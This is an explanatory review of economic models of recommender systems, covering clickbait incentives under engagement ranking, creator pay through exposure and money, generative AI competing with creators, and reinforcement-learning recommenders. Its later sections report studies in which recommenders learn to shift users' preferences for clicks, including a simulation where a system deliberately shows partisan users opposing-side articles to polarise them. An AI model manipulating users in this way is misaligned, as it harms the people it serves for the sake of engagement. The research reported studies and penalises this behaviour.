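
| Ranking by | Cost of tricks, γ | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1.500 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.658 | 0.996 | 0.021 |
| Engagement | 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.576 | 0.782 | 0.053 |
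| Quality | Any | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| Random choice | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under engagement ranking, quality falls as tricks take more effort. Creators will put in at most 1 unit of effort to win the user, divided between quality and tricks. When tricks take no effort, the most ambitious creator puts all of it into quality. When γ = 0.5, that creator puts 0.4 into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls in this way with any number of creators, as long as all users have the same tolerance and content made without effort is not too unpleasant.

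They suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But the last column shows that the user gains nothing when tricks take no effort and a little when they take a lot, because any extra quality comes with enough extra tricks to cancel its value. If publishing the rules made tricks easier, users in this example would see better posts but be very slightly worse off.

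Ranking by quality is much better for users and removes any reason for creators to use tricks, but it is an idealised benchmark because platforms can rarely observe quality directly. If all users tolerate tricks equally, engagement ranking delivers the same quality only when tricks are free, and users still have to put up with them.

Random recommendations also do better for users than engagement ranking here. Effort does not improve a creator's chances of being recommended at random, so no creator exerts any, and the user receives an effortless post worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations are strictly better whenever users have the same tolerance and a is positive. If a is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule. The result depends on effortless content being worth seeing, which is plausible for friends' holiday photos but not for automated spam.

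When users' tolerances differ, either engagement ranking or random recommendation can be better for them. Tolerant users sometimes receive a post designed for more sensitive users and keep some of its value. In the version based on viewing sessions, Immorlica and colleagues find cases where engagement ranking beats random recommendation when two groups' tolerances are fairly close, and cases where it does worse when the tolerances are far apart.

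### How engagement ranking can reduce engagement

If all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, but it can produce less when tolerances differ. Suppose tricks are free, half of users have a tolerance of 0.5, and the other half refuse posts with more than a trace of tricks. The value of an effortless post is still 1, and two creators compete.

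| Users | Engagement when ranking by engagement | Engagement when ranking by quality |
|---|---|---|
| All tolerant | 1.500 | 0.667 |
| All sensitive | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Half of each | 0.411 | 0.667 |

A post with enough tricks to win over tolerant users drives away sensitive ones, so each creator must aim at one group. In equilibrium, they choose a group at random, with equal probability. Because one group is a smaller prize than the whole audience, they invest less. Posts for sensitive users have a quality of at most 0.5, and posts for tolerant users at most 0.25. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at tolerant users, and sensitive users find nothing they want. Under quality ranking, a single post can win both groups, so both creators compete for the whole audience.

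Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can lose in this way when there are many levels of tolerance, and their numerical estimates suggest that two levels are enough. The proof assumes that there are two creators and that tricks are free. On a platform with thousands of creators, few groups would be left with nothing, so the loss might be much smaller. Still, the result gives a platform that cares only about engagement a reason to try ranking by quality, even if it can measure quality only roughly, through occasional user surveys.

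### The test on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Participants had rated how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, for each of the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers used anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality.

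Angrier tweets tended to have more likes. The rank correlation between anger and likes, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological feed. For political tweets, the correlations were 0.092 and 0.138, respectively. For non-political tweets, they were 0.048 and 0.004, the latter indistinguishable from zero.

These correlations are real but weak, and they are poor evidence for the model because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, angrier tweets will get more of them even if they are no better, as one would expect if anger were a trick. The correlations were also positive for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, so emotional tweets of any kind may get more likes. A better test would use a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as independent ratings of accuracy.

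### Platforms that learn slowly

Hu and colleagues find a different reason for low quality, which applies even when creators cannot use tricks. In their model, creators make new content every period, and the platform has to choose whom to recommend before it sees that content. It relies on each creator's record, so it can only reward good work later.

The platform uses a standard learning algorithm, Hedge, which recommends creators with better records more often. A learning rate, η, controls how strongly the record counts. The algorithm here also makes 10% of its choices at random. Engineers often lower η over time, for example by setting it to 1/√t in period t, so that the algorithm's recommendations change less as evidence accumulates.

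Suppose that content of quality p costs p². Creators discount the future, so a reward in the next period is worth only β times as much as one today. Making content of quality p instead of nothing raises the creator's chance of being recommended in any later period by at most 0.9ηp. Adding up all later periods, with discounting, gives a benefit of at most

0.9ηp × β/(1 − β).

This must be at least the cost, p², so p cannot exceed 0.9η × β/(1 − β). The table gives the limit for a patient and an impatient creator.

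| Period | Highest quality, patient creator (β = 0.9) | Highest quality, impatient creator (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.0009 |

Creators' effort falls towards zero because one more good video hardly changes a long record. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a platform that learns only from the content it recommends. In both cases, cautious learning would work well if quality were fixed, but it weakens creators' incentive to maintain quality.

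Raising the learning rate, which seems the obvious remedy, may leave no equilibrium in which all creators make the same choices. Hu and colleagues instead propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. They set the threshold just below the quality at which the cost of making content equals the discounted value of an equal share of the next period's recommendations. With two patient creators, this keeps quality at almost 0.67 until the final period, but with ten it is only 0.3 because each can expect a smaller share. A more elaborate version sets separate standards for creators who serve different kinds of users.

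Hu and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms are unlikely to use these exact algorithms. The problem should be smaller on a feed such as X's, which predicts responses to each post and so can favour a good one straight away, and larger where a creator's reputation counts for more than the individual item. The remedy also requires the platform to observe the quality of everything creators make, and a lifetime ban for one bad video would be hard to defend.

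### Whether creators respond to attention

All of these models assume that creators change what they do when their exposure changes. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) tested part of this assumption on Reddit, where most people post anonymously and the site does not pay them. Using data on two billion posts, he compared people whose posts went viral, which he defined as reaching the 80th percentile of upvotes (Reddit's likes), with people whose posts did not. In the month after going viral, people posted 183% more per day. In a sample of 9,000 TikTok creators, the increase was 190%.

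Srinivasan shows that people who went viral had posted at about the same rate as the comparison group beforehand, and that their posting rose suddenly before the increase faded. This does not look like the steady gain in skill of people who were improving anyway. On TikTok, creators may also have been responding to the prospect of money.

Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which automated accounts added comments written by a language model to randomly chosen Reddit posts. The study followed about 90,000 people for a week. Those who received three comments produced 15% more posts, after adjusting for quality. Those who received six produced no more than usual. Other Reddit users disliked the comments in the six-comment group more and were more likely to accuse the accounts of being bots, which may partly explain why six comments didn't increase posting. An earlier Facebook experiment that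 Srinivasan cites found a much smaller response, with 10% more feedback leading to 0.7% more new posts.

The first 20 upvotes increased posting substantially and the next 200 added only modestly to the effect, so the first bit of attention seems to matter most. If so, a winner-take-all rule may discourage many people who would have kept posting for a small audience. In Srinivasan's theoretical model, a platform may gain by showing some low-quality posts, because the attention keeps their creators posting and some of their later posts will be good.

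These measurements concern how much people post, but the clickbait model depends on people changing the kind of content they make. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, review evidence that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes, even when the posts are inaccurate, and that sharing them can become a habit. Facebook found internally that publishers and political parties wrote angrier posts after the 2018 ranking change, which also suggests that people adapt their content, though this finding did not come from a randomised experiment.

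### Why user experiments can miss changes in supply

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that research has concentrated too much on whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs. People also learn from ranking what kinds of posts spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A feed could therefore do serious damage even if experiments find little short-term effect on users' attitudes. The article is a commentary and does not measure the effect on what is available.

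The logic is sound, because people in both arms of an ordinary experiment choose from the same pool of content. If engagement ranking has already made that pool worse, it is worse for both groups, so the difference between them does not measure that effect.

In the clickbait model, a small experiment could fail to detect a large effect. Suppose tricks are free, every user has a tolerance of 0.5, and the platform tries quality ranking on 1% of users. Creators continue to make content for the other 99%. In that content, the post with the highest quality also has the most tricks, so both rules recommend the same post and the experiment shows no difference. If the platform switched everyone to quality ranking, creators would abandon the tricks. The average user's gain would rise from 0 to 1.667, and engagement would fall from 1.5 to 0.667.

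To detect such an effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for most of a creator's audience, perhaps by randomising whole countries or language communities, and then wait for creators to adapt.

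## Paying creators in exposure and money

The ranking rule was fixed in most of the games between creators, but a platform can also choose the rule with creators' reactions in mind. It rewards creators largely with exposure, but the more attention viewers give to posts, the less willing they are to sit through advertisements. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, work out how an advertising-funded platform should divide attention between posts and advertisements.

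### The platform's problem

In the model, a creator of ability θ who exerts effort e produces content of quality θe. Effort reduces the creator's payoff by e, and an audience of size X adds u(X). The platform sees the content's quality but not the creator's ability or effort. Each viewer likes one category of content and values each unit of quality in it at v, which only the viewer knows. Each unit of attention reduces the viewer's payoff by c, whether it goes to content in that category, other content or advertisements. The platform earns z for each unit of attention that goes to advertisements.

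The platform announces an effort level and an exposure for each ability, and a feed for each type of viewer. Let Q(v) be the total quality of wanted content in the feed meant for viewers with valuation v, and A(v) the attention that the whole feed takes, advertisements included. The platform chooses its terms to

maximise z × (total attention to advertisements)

subject to these conditions:

- Creators take part: u(X(θ)) − e(θ) ≥ 0
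- Viewers take part: vQ(v) − cA(v) ≥ 0
- Creators do not pose as less or more able: u(X(θ)) − e(θ) ≥ u(X(θ′)) − θ′e(θ′)/θ
- Viewers do not prefer another feed: vQ(v) − cA(v) ≥ vQ(v′) − cA(v′)

The participation constraints require exposure to be worth a creator's effort and a feed to be worth a viewer's attention. The other two conditions are incentive compatibility constraints. A creator of ability θ can pass for one of ability θ′ by matching that creator's quality, θ′e(θ′), which takes effort θ′e(θ′)/θ. The terms must not let the creator gain by doing this. Likewise, they must not let a keen viewer gain by acting like a lukewarm one to get fewer advertisements.

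### Why small audiences do not pay

A full-information illustration, in which the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes, shows how exposure works as pay. Suppose that a creator of ability 1 who receives attention X exerts effort √X, that viewers value quality at 0.5 per unit of effort, and that attention costs 1. Then

net viewer surplus = 0.5·X·√X − X

| Audience, X | Effort | Value to viewers | Cost of their attention | Net surplus |
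|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 13.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

With an audience of 9, viewers will tolerate 4.5 units of advertising before leaving, so the platform can turn the whole surplus into revenue. With an audience below 4, the creator puts in too little effort to make the video worth watching, and the platform would have to remove advertisements to compensate. Larger audiences are more profitable because each additional viewer leads the creator to put in more effort, which benefits everyone who watches the video.

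For a creator of ability θ, the break-even audience is 4/θ². If only nine people like the category, a creator needs an ability of at least 0.67 to break even. Attention jumps from zero to all nine viewers as ability crosses that level, which Chen and colleagues call the "attention cliff". In a category with three fans, the required ability is 1.15, so a niche subject needs more talented creators to survive.

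The cliff depends on creators making almost no effort without an audience. A hobbyist of ability 1 who would put in an effort of 3 anyway gives each viewer a benefit of 1.5 for a cost of 1, so the hobbyist is worth showing even to one person.

### Attention subsidies

The platform sometimes gains by showing people content that is not worth their time. Suppose that four of the nine fans value quality at 0.8 and the other five at 0.3, and that the creator again has ability 1. If only the first four watch, the creator's effort is 2 and each viewer gains 0.6. If all nine watch, effort rises to 3, so the first four gain 1.4 each and the other five lose 0.1 each. Total surplus increases from 2.4 to 5.1, so the platform shows the video to all nine.

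Chen and colleagues call such recommendations attention subsidies. Those that waste the least attention go to people with a mild interest in the creator's category. For very able creators, the platform also recommends their work to people with no interest in the subject. In their example, a creator of ability 2 with nine fans produces a surplus of 18. Adding 11 uninterested viewers raises the creator's effort from 3 to about 4.5 and the surplus to 20.2, after accounting for the attention those viewers waste. For a creator of ability 1, adding the same viewers would reduce the surplus.

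Viewers tolerate some content they dislike because they judge the feed as a whole and cannot pick out the good parts in advance. That is plausible for a photo, which people have already seen by the time they know they dislike it, but less so for a ten-minute video, which they can stop watching. For exposure to work as a reward, creators must also value attention from people who do not care for their work, and sponsors may pay little for such an audience. Chen and colleagues find that the argument still holds if creators value this attention less than that of fans, as long as they place some value on it.

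A subsidy can also keep a creator from leaving. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes eight users and two creators, each of whom quits if fewer than four people watch. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the second creator quits and three users have to settle for the first. If it instead sends the second creator one of the five users who is nearly indifferent, both creators stay. If this lowers that user's utility by 0.1 per visit and spares the other three a loss of 0.6 each, the platform gives up 0.1 in utility to gain 1.8.

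Boutilier and colleagues use the example to argue that recommender design belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules to produce a desired outcome. Their research agenda is much broader than Chen and colleagues' model. It includes creators who care about steady traffic or a varied audience, and it leaves open how the platform should weigh one party's gain against another's loss. It offers no general rule for choosing whom to subsidise.

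### What private information costs

Now suppose only creators know their abilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only viewers know their valuations, which are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The category still has nine viewers, and attention still costs 1.

A creator at the minimum ability θ exerts effort 3 to reach nine viewers and so produces quality 3θ. More able creators can match this quality with less effort, and economists call the benefit they keep an information rent. If the platform let in creators of ability 0.67, most of the others could also settle for quality 2 and the average viewer would gain nothing, so the platform sets a higher minimum ability.

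The share of creators who clear the bar is proportional to 2 − θ. The least keen viewers limit the advertising, because the platform cannot tell them apart from the others, and dropping them would not pay here. Each creator therefore supports advertising in proportion to 0.4 × 3θ − 1. The platform chooses θ to maximise

(2 − θ)(1.2θ − 1),

which gives θ = 1.42. A planner who ran the platform without advertisements, purely for viewers' benefit, would count the average valuation of 0.5 and maximise (2 − θ)(1.5θ − 1).

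| Who sets the terms | Minimum ability | Share of creators shown | Quality at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with full information | 0.67 | 67% | 2 |
| Planner, with private information | 1.33 | 33% | 4 |
| Advertising-funded platform, with private information | 1.42 | 29% | 4.25 |

With full information, the platform and the planner make the same recommendations and differ only in who keeps the surplus. With private information, the platform is more selective than the planner because it ignores gains to keen viewers that it cannot turn into advertising revenue. It may therefore drop a niche category that the planner would keep. In this example, though, private information excludes far more creators than the advertising model does.

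The planner also uses attention subsidies, so an irrelevant post in a feed does not prove that the platform put revenue before its users.

Private information also makes content more uniform. On the platform in the example, creators with abilities from 1.42 to 1.83 all produce quality 4.25, and the more able among them work less. Better work brings a larger audience only for creators with abilities above 1.83, because that is where the platform starts to add viewers from other categories.

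### When money replaces exposure

Exposure is worth a lot to creators because most of their income comes from sources other than platforms' payments. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast by the research company EMARKETER that American social media creators would get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and 24.4% from platforms' payments.

A platform can also pay creators in cash, and should use whichever reward is cheaper. Each additional unit of exposure costs the platform z, the revenue it would have earned from an advertisement. If the creator values that exposure at more than z, exposure is the cheaper reward.

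Chen and colleagues prove that when exposure has diminishing returns, the platform pays cash only to the most able creators. Suppose an audience of X brings a creator 6√X from sponsors, so one more viewer is worth 3/√X. If an advertisement earns 0.5 per unit of attention, the platform should expand a very able creator's audience to 36 and pay any further reward in cash. If advertising income rises to 0.75, it should switch to cash at 16.

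In this model, higher advertising income leads to fewer irrelevant recommendations, because users' attention becomes too valuable to give to creators as a reward. Restrictions on targeted advertising could have the opposite effect, since they make attention less profitable and the platform then gives up less income when it rewards creators with exposure.

### New and growing creators

These terms assume that the platform can observe quality, which is hard to do when a creator has just joined. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes giving each newcomer a guaranteed number of early views and a one-time bounty for passing a published threshold. The guaranteed views should come as early as possible because creators discount later rewards.

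The threshold should be neither too easy nor too hard. Suppose a newcomer gets ten views and needs five successes, such as completed views, to earn a $100 bounty. Raising the chance of success per view from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of earning the bounty from 62% to 83%, which adds $21 to the expected reward. Raising the chance per view from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only $3. Nguyen also gives a budgeting rule, which is to adjust guaranteed views and bounties until the last unit of each adds the same value relative to its cost.

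Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, look further ahead, to creators who build up followers who later pay for subscriptions. In a simple case of their model, sending one more viewer to a creator is worth

ρ[1 + ρ(1 − s)],

where ρ is the creator's capability and s is the share of potential followers already gained. A star with ρ = 1 and s = 0.9 is worth 1.1 per viewer, while a newcomer with ρ = 0.8 is worth 1.44. The platform should send everyone to the newcomer until s reaches about 53%, then divide traffic between them. But a newcomer with ρ = 0.6 is worth only 0.96, less than the star would be with no followers left to gain, and should never get any traffic.

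This threshold resembles the attention cliff but has a different cause. Capability is fixed in this model, so exposure builds an audience but does not induce effort. In Wang and colleagues' numerical experiments, simple rules of thumb earned up to 25% less revenue than the best policy.

### Reward rules that spread creators out

Paying more for better content can still leave too many creators making the same thing. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) study payment rules under which better-matched content earns more and total pay never falls when a creator's match improves. Payment in proportion to exposure or engagement usually meets both conditions.

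Suppose ten creators serve 20 users, each of whom looks at one post. Eleven users follow a popular trend, and the other nine each have a different niche interest. If the platform pays 1 for each user served and all ten creators follow the trend, each earns 1.1. Switching to a niche would bring only 1, so nobody moves and nine users get nothing, although the ten creators could serve all 20. Yao and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind has the same problem, and that in large versions of the game where users look at K posts, such a rule achieves at most K/(K + 1) of the possible welfare, which is half for K = 1 and five-sixths for K = 5.

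The proposed remedy lets total pay fall when a subject becomes crowded. In the simplest version, the creator of the best-matched post earns the difference between its match score and the runner-up's. Two creators who serve the trend equally well then earn nothing from it, while a creator alone in a niche still earns 1. So one creator stays with the trend and the other nine spread across the niches. If the payments are chosen suitably, any change that benefits a creator raises total welfare by the same amount, although creators may settle on an arrangement that is only locally best.

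One drawback of the rule is that a good copy wipes out the original creator's pay. Yao and colleagues also assume that the platform knows exactly how well each post matches each user. If the platform uses predicted clicks instead, the rule will spread creators across different kinds of clickbait.

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, also pay for what each creator adds, but under a fixed budget. Their platform sees who contributes and what any set of contributions is worth. It does not know what contributing costs each creator, and it cannot order anyone to take part. It pays creator i

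budget × (value with everyone − value without i) ÷ (value with everyone).

Suppose the budget is $100. A cooking channel adds 4 to the platform's value. Two similar football channels would each add 5 alone but add only 6 together, so the total is 10. The cooking channel receives $40 and each football channel receives $10. If one football channel leaves because its costs exceed $10, the total falls to 9 and the remaining football channel's pay rises to $56.

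This rule secures at least 49.7% of the value the platform could have bought had it known every cost, provided that contributions have diminishing returns and no creator's cost exceeds 1% of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no fixed formula that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. Payments under such a formula stay the same whatever the costs are, so terms that suit one set of creators can fail badly with another. The Shapley value, a better-known method, averages what each creator adds over every order in which the creators could have joined, but it may leave no stable set of participants.

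### How platforms pay in practice

Chen and colleagues point out that TikTok and YouTube combine exposure with payment programmes, and that large payments often go to leading influencers, as their model predicts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 report that earning $2,000 from YouTube's advertising revenue took about a million views. Exposure was probably the larger reward for most creators. The model matches these programmes only loosely, because a share of advertising revenue grows with a creator's audience, whereas in the model cash takes over as the reward when the audience stops growing.

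Platforms do send traffic to new creators, as Wang and colleagues note of TikTok's "For You" feed. This is closer to Nguyen's guaranteed views than to a strict cliff, though a platform has to show a newcomer's work to someone before it can judge the creator's ability.

The more distinctive predictions remain untested. Nobody has shown that recommendations drop to zero at a certain ability, or that creators of different talent settle on the same quality. Advertising prices vary by season and country, so a platform could check whether it recommends fewer irrelevant posts when prices are high. It could also pay creators for added value in a few subject areas, a rule Yao and colleagues tried only in simulations, and count how many creators move into neglected areas.

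### Pay when generative AI competes

Generative AI competes with the creators whose work it learns from, and the obvious remedy of paying them for training data can have unexpected effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace where customers either buy a creator's picture or prompt an AI system trained on creators' pictures. The payment scheme follows that of the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

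In an example based on the model, two creators make work of quality 0.9 and 0.6, and the AI's output has quality 0.8. Each creator receives half of the revenue from their own sales. If the platform must also pay for training data, the two creators split half of the AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for training data | Payment for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.47 | 0.85 |
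| Stronger creator's share of sales | 42.7% | 5% |
| Weaker creator's share of sales | 12.7% | 0% |
| AI's share of sales | 44.6% | 95% |
| Stronger creator's net income | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Weaker creator's net income | 0 | 0.16 |
| Customers' gain | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Platform's revenue after payments | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The AI's quality and price are the same in both columns. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep creators' prices low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales, because she would take her training data with her if she left. Once her share of AI revenue is enough to keep her, the platform can raise the price of human work and steer customers to the AI.

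Both creators earn more and might welcome the change, but customers lose nearly all of their gain. Luo and colleagues hold the quality of creators' work fixed, so their model cannot show whether a creator whose pictures no longer sell would keep making good ones, though an equal split of AI revenue gives her little reason to.

A platform may instead want to encourage human work without knowing which posts are human. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a fixed bonus for any post that earns more than a set amount. In the model, AI output costs nothing to make but is spread randomly across styles, leaving some oversupplied and others undersupplied. If a style has demand p and supply q, each post in it earns an amount proportional to (p/q)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a post in a style with four times as much demand as supply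 earns four times as much as a post in a style with four times as much supply as demand.

High revenue is thus a sign of scarcity, and the bonus makes it worthwhile for people to make posts by hand in scarce styles. AI posts that happen to be in a scarce style also earn the bonus, but spam in crowded styles does not. Chaimanowong shows that, under certain conditions, no other payment scheme earns the platform more, though some combinations of threshold and bonus leave no equilibrium. The scheme depends on the assumption that the style of AI output is random. If creators can easily direct software to scarce styles, the bonus will reward AI posts as readily as human ones.

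Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, consider a platform that buys work from people and uses it to generate more. Creators know their own costs, so the platform needs participation and incentive constraints like those in Chen and colleagues' model. Suppose it needs ten units of content, and x units of human work let the AI make another √x. It then buys 7.3 units from people and generates 2.7. When work in one field also helps the AI in another, the platform may buy more of it than the first field's audience needs. Buying through data brokers lowers the platform's revenue and total welfare, because large public contracts reveal what the platform will pay, which weakens its control over creators' incentives.

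Ai and colleagues conclude that human creators will not disappear from any field. This follows largely from their assumptions that AI can produce nothing without new human work and that it learns most from the first few units of that work. A system that had already learned enough from older work would not need to keep buying new work.

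## Systems that change their users' preferences

The models so far assume that each user's tastes are fixed, even when the user's impulsive and reflective sides disagree. If recommendations can alter those tastes, a platform can raise engagement by changing them as well as by improving its feed.

### From the next click to the sum of clicks

Engineers who want a recommender to take later behaviour into account often treat the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out its parts:

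- The state is what the system knows about the user, usually a record of recent recommendations and clicks.
- An action is an item, or a set of items, that the system recommends.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The reward is a number that measures success, such as 1 for a click.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

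Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which software learns, by trial and error, a policy for choosing actions. The policy should maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward in the first period, and so on up to some horizon. With a horizon of one, only the next click matters.

Suppose that item A earns an average of 0.6 clicks in each of two periods. Item B earns an average of 0.5 in the first period but changes the user, who then clicks 0.9 times in the second. A one-step optimiser picks A. A two-step optimiser that counts both periods equally picks B, which earns 1.4 clicks against 1.2. If it discounts the second period by a factor γ, it picks B whenever γ is above one third. To learn this, the optimiser needs only data in which people who saw B clicked more the next time, not an instruction to change users or a concept of preference.

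Longer horizons strengthen this incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves that a system with a long enough horizon will make a single, irreversible change in a user if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. In the example, the gain is 0.3 clicks per period, so the system would recover even an initial loss of 30 clicks after 100 periods.

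A short horizon is not a complete defence, because some kinds of influence earn clicks immediately. Suppose a clickbait video earns 0.8 clicks now but makes the user so wary that the next recommendation earns only 0.3, while an ordinary video earns 0.6 now and leaves the next recommendation at 0.6. A system that maximises clicks over one step shows the clickbait, but one that maximises them over two steps shows the ordinary video, because the total is 1.2 rather than 1.1. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

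Platforms also have commercial reasons to consider the later effects of their recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a live recommender that learns from the engagement that follows a recommendation, which engineers can observe sooner and in greater volume than retention. In online A/B tests, the method raised both engagement and retention, but neither measure can show whether users' tastes changed.

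### Incentives that training can reveal

A recommender may exploit its influence over users even when its designers set it to look only one step ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that change their own input data. A news recommender can do this by altering its readers' interests, or by driving some readers away and keeping those whose clicks are easier to predict. An incentive to change the data is "hidden" if the learning method never acts on it.

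Krueger and colleagues test for hidden incentives with a game that a learner plays against its past self. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is set to zero, so only the present reward counts and a learner that works as intended should defect.

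Ordinary training produced learners that defected. Adding population-based training changed the results, although the reward stayed the same. This method runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating receives the benefits of its earlier choices by the time selection happens, so cooperation can spread.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, and where readers who dislike the top article visit less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the finding concerns only how much the training method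 added to them.

As a remedy, they rotated learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. The problem may extend beyond this training method. A company that runs several one-step recommenders for months and keeps the one with the highest engagement is also selecting for long-run effects on users.

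### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for influencing users' opinions as a means to later reward. They define a recommender as exploiting tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. This definition does not depend on what the software intends, but nobody can run the comparison outside a simulation.

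In one simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. This assumption simplifies research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

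Tampering with a user's preferences can increase total clicks. Suppose, hypothetically, that each right-wing article raises this user's click rate on left-wing articles by five percentage points. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 (0.7 + 17.25).

The system learned a similar strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to make them click more.

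Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the most successful source. It earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that good results do not require tampering. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarises users, though unintentionally. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a learning algorithm that provably approaches the best policy, so the simulation shows which strategy earns the most reward in this small environment, but it does not show that a large commercial system would find the same strategy.

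### Predicting and penalising shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that, before launching a recommender, platforms predict how it would change users' preferences. They trained a neural network on simulated histories of what a recommender offered and what users chose. The network learned to infer users' preferences from these choices and to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

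They then changed the objective to

engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences.

"Natural" preferences are those the user would develop with a recommender that chose at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how strongly the objective discourages other changes.

In the example with items A and B, suppose the changed user's second-period clicks are worth only 0.2 by the user's initial tastes. By those tastes, A is worth 1.2 over the two periods and B is worth 0.7. If only the term for initial preferences is added to the objective, A scores 1.2 + 1.2ν₁ and B scores 1.4 + 0.7ν₁, so the two-step optimiser switches back to A when ν₁ exceeds 0.4.

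The table gives the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The penalised versions gave equal weight to each of their three terms.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
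| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system achieved the highest engagement, but with content that users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though a platform funded by advertising might well consider it large. The penalty increased engagement for the one-step system, which was possible because choosing the best next item had not maximised total engagement.

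A real platform could not read its users' preferences directly and would have to rely on the network's predictions. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the unpenalised long-horizon system this way, the predicted sum of the three measures was 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36. The predictions still ranked both penalised systems far above the unpenalised ones, so they may be more useful for comparing recommenders than for certifying that one is safe. The method also assumes that the link between preferences and choices is known. In the simulation, users were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, which rewarded the system for moving them towards the more predictable regions.

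### Users who resist drift

Users in these simulations accept whatever influence the feed has. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who notice their opinions drifting and click less. An opinion x lies between −1 and 1, x₀ is the user's original opinion, and u is the position of the recommended item. The next opinion is

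αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u after a click, and

(αx₀ + βx)/(α + β) otherwise.

The weights α and β measure the influence of a person's original and latest opinions, respectively. People who stop clicking therefore return to their original view.

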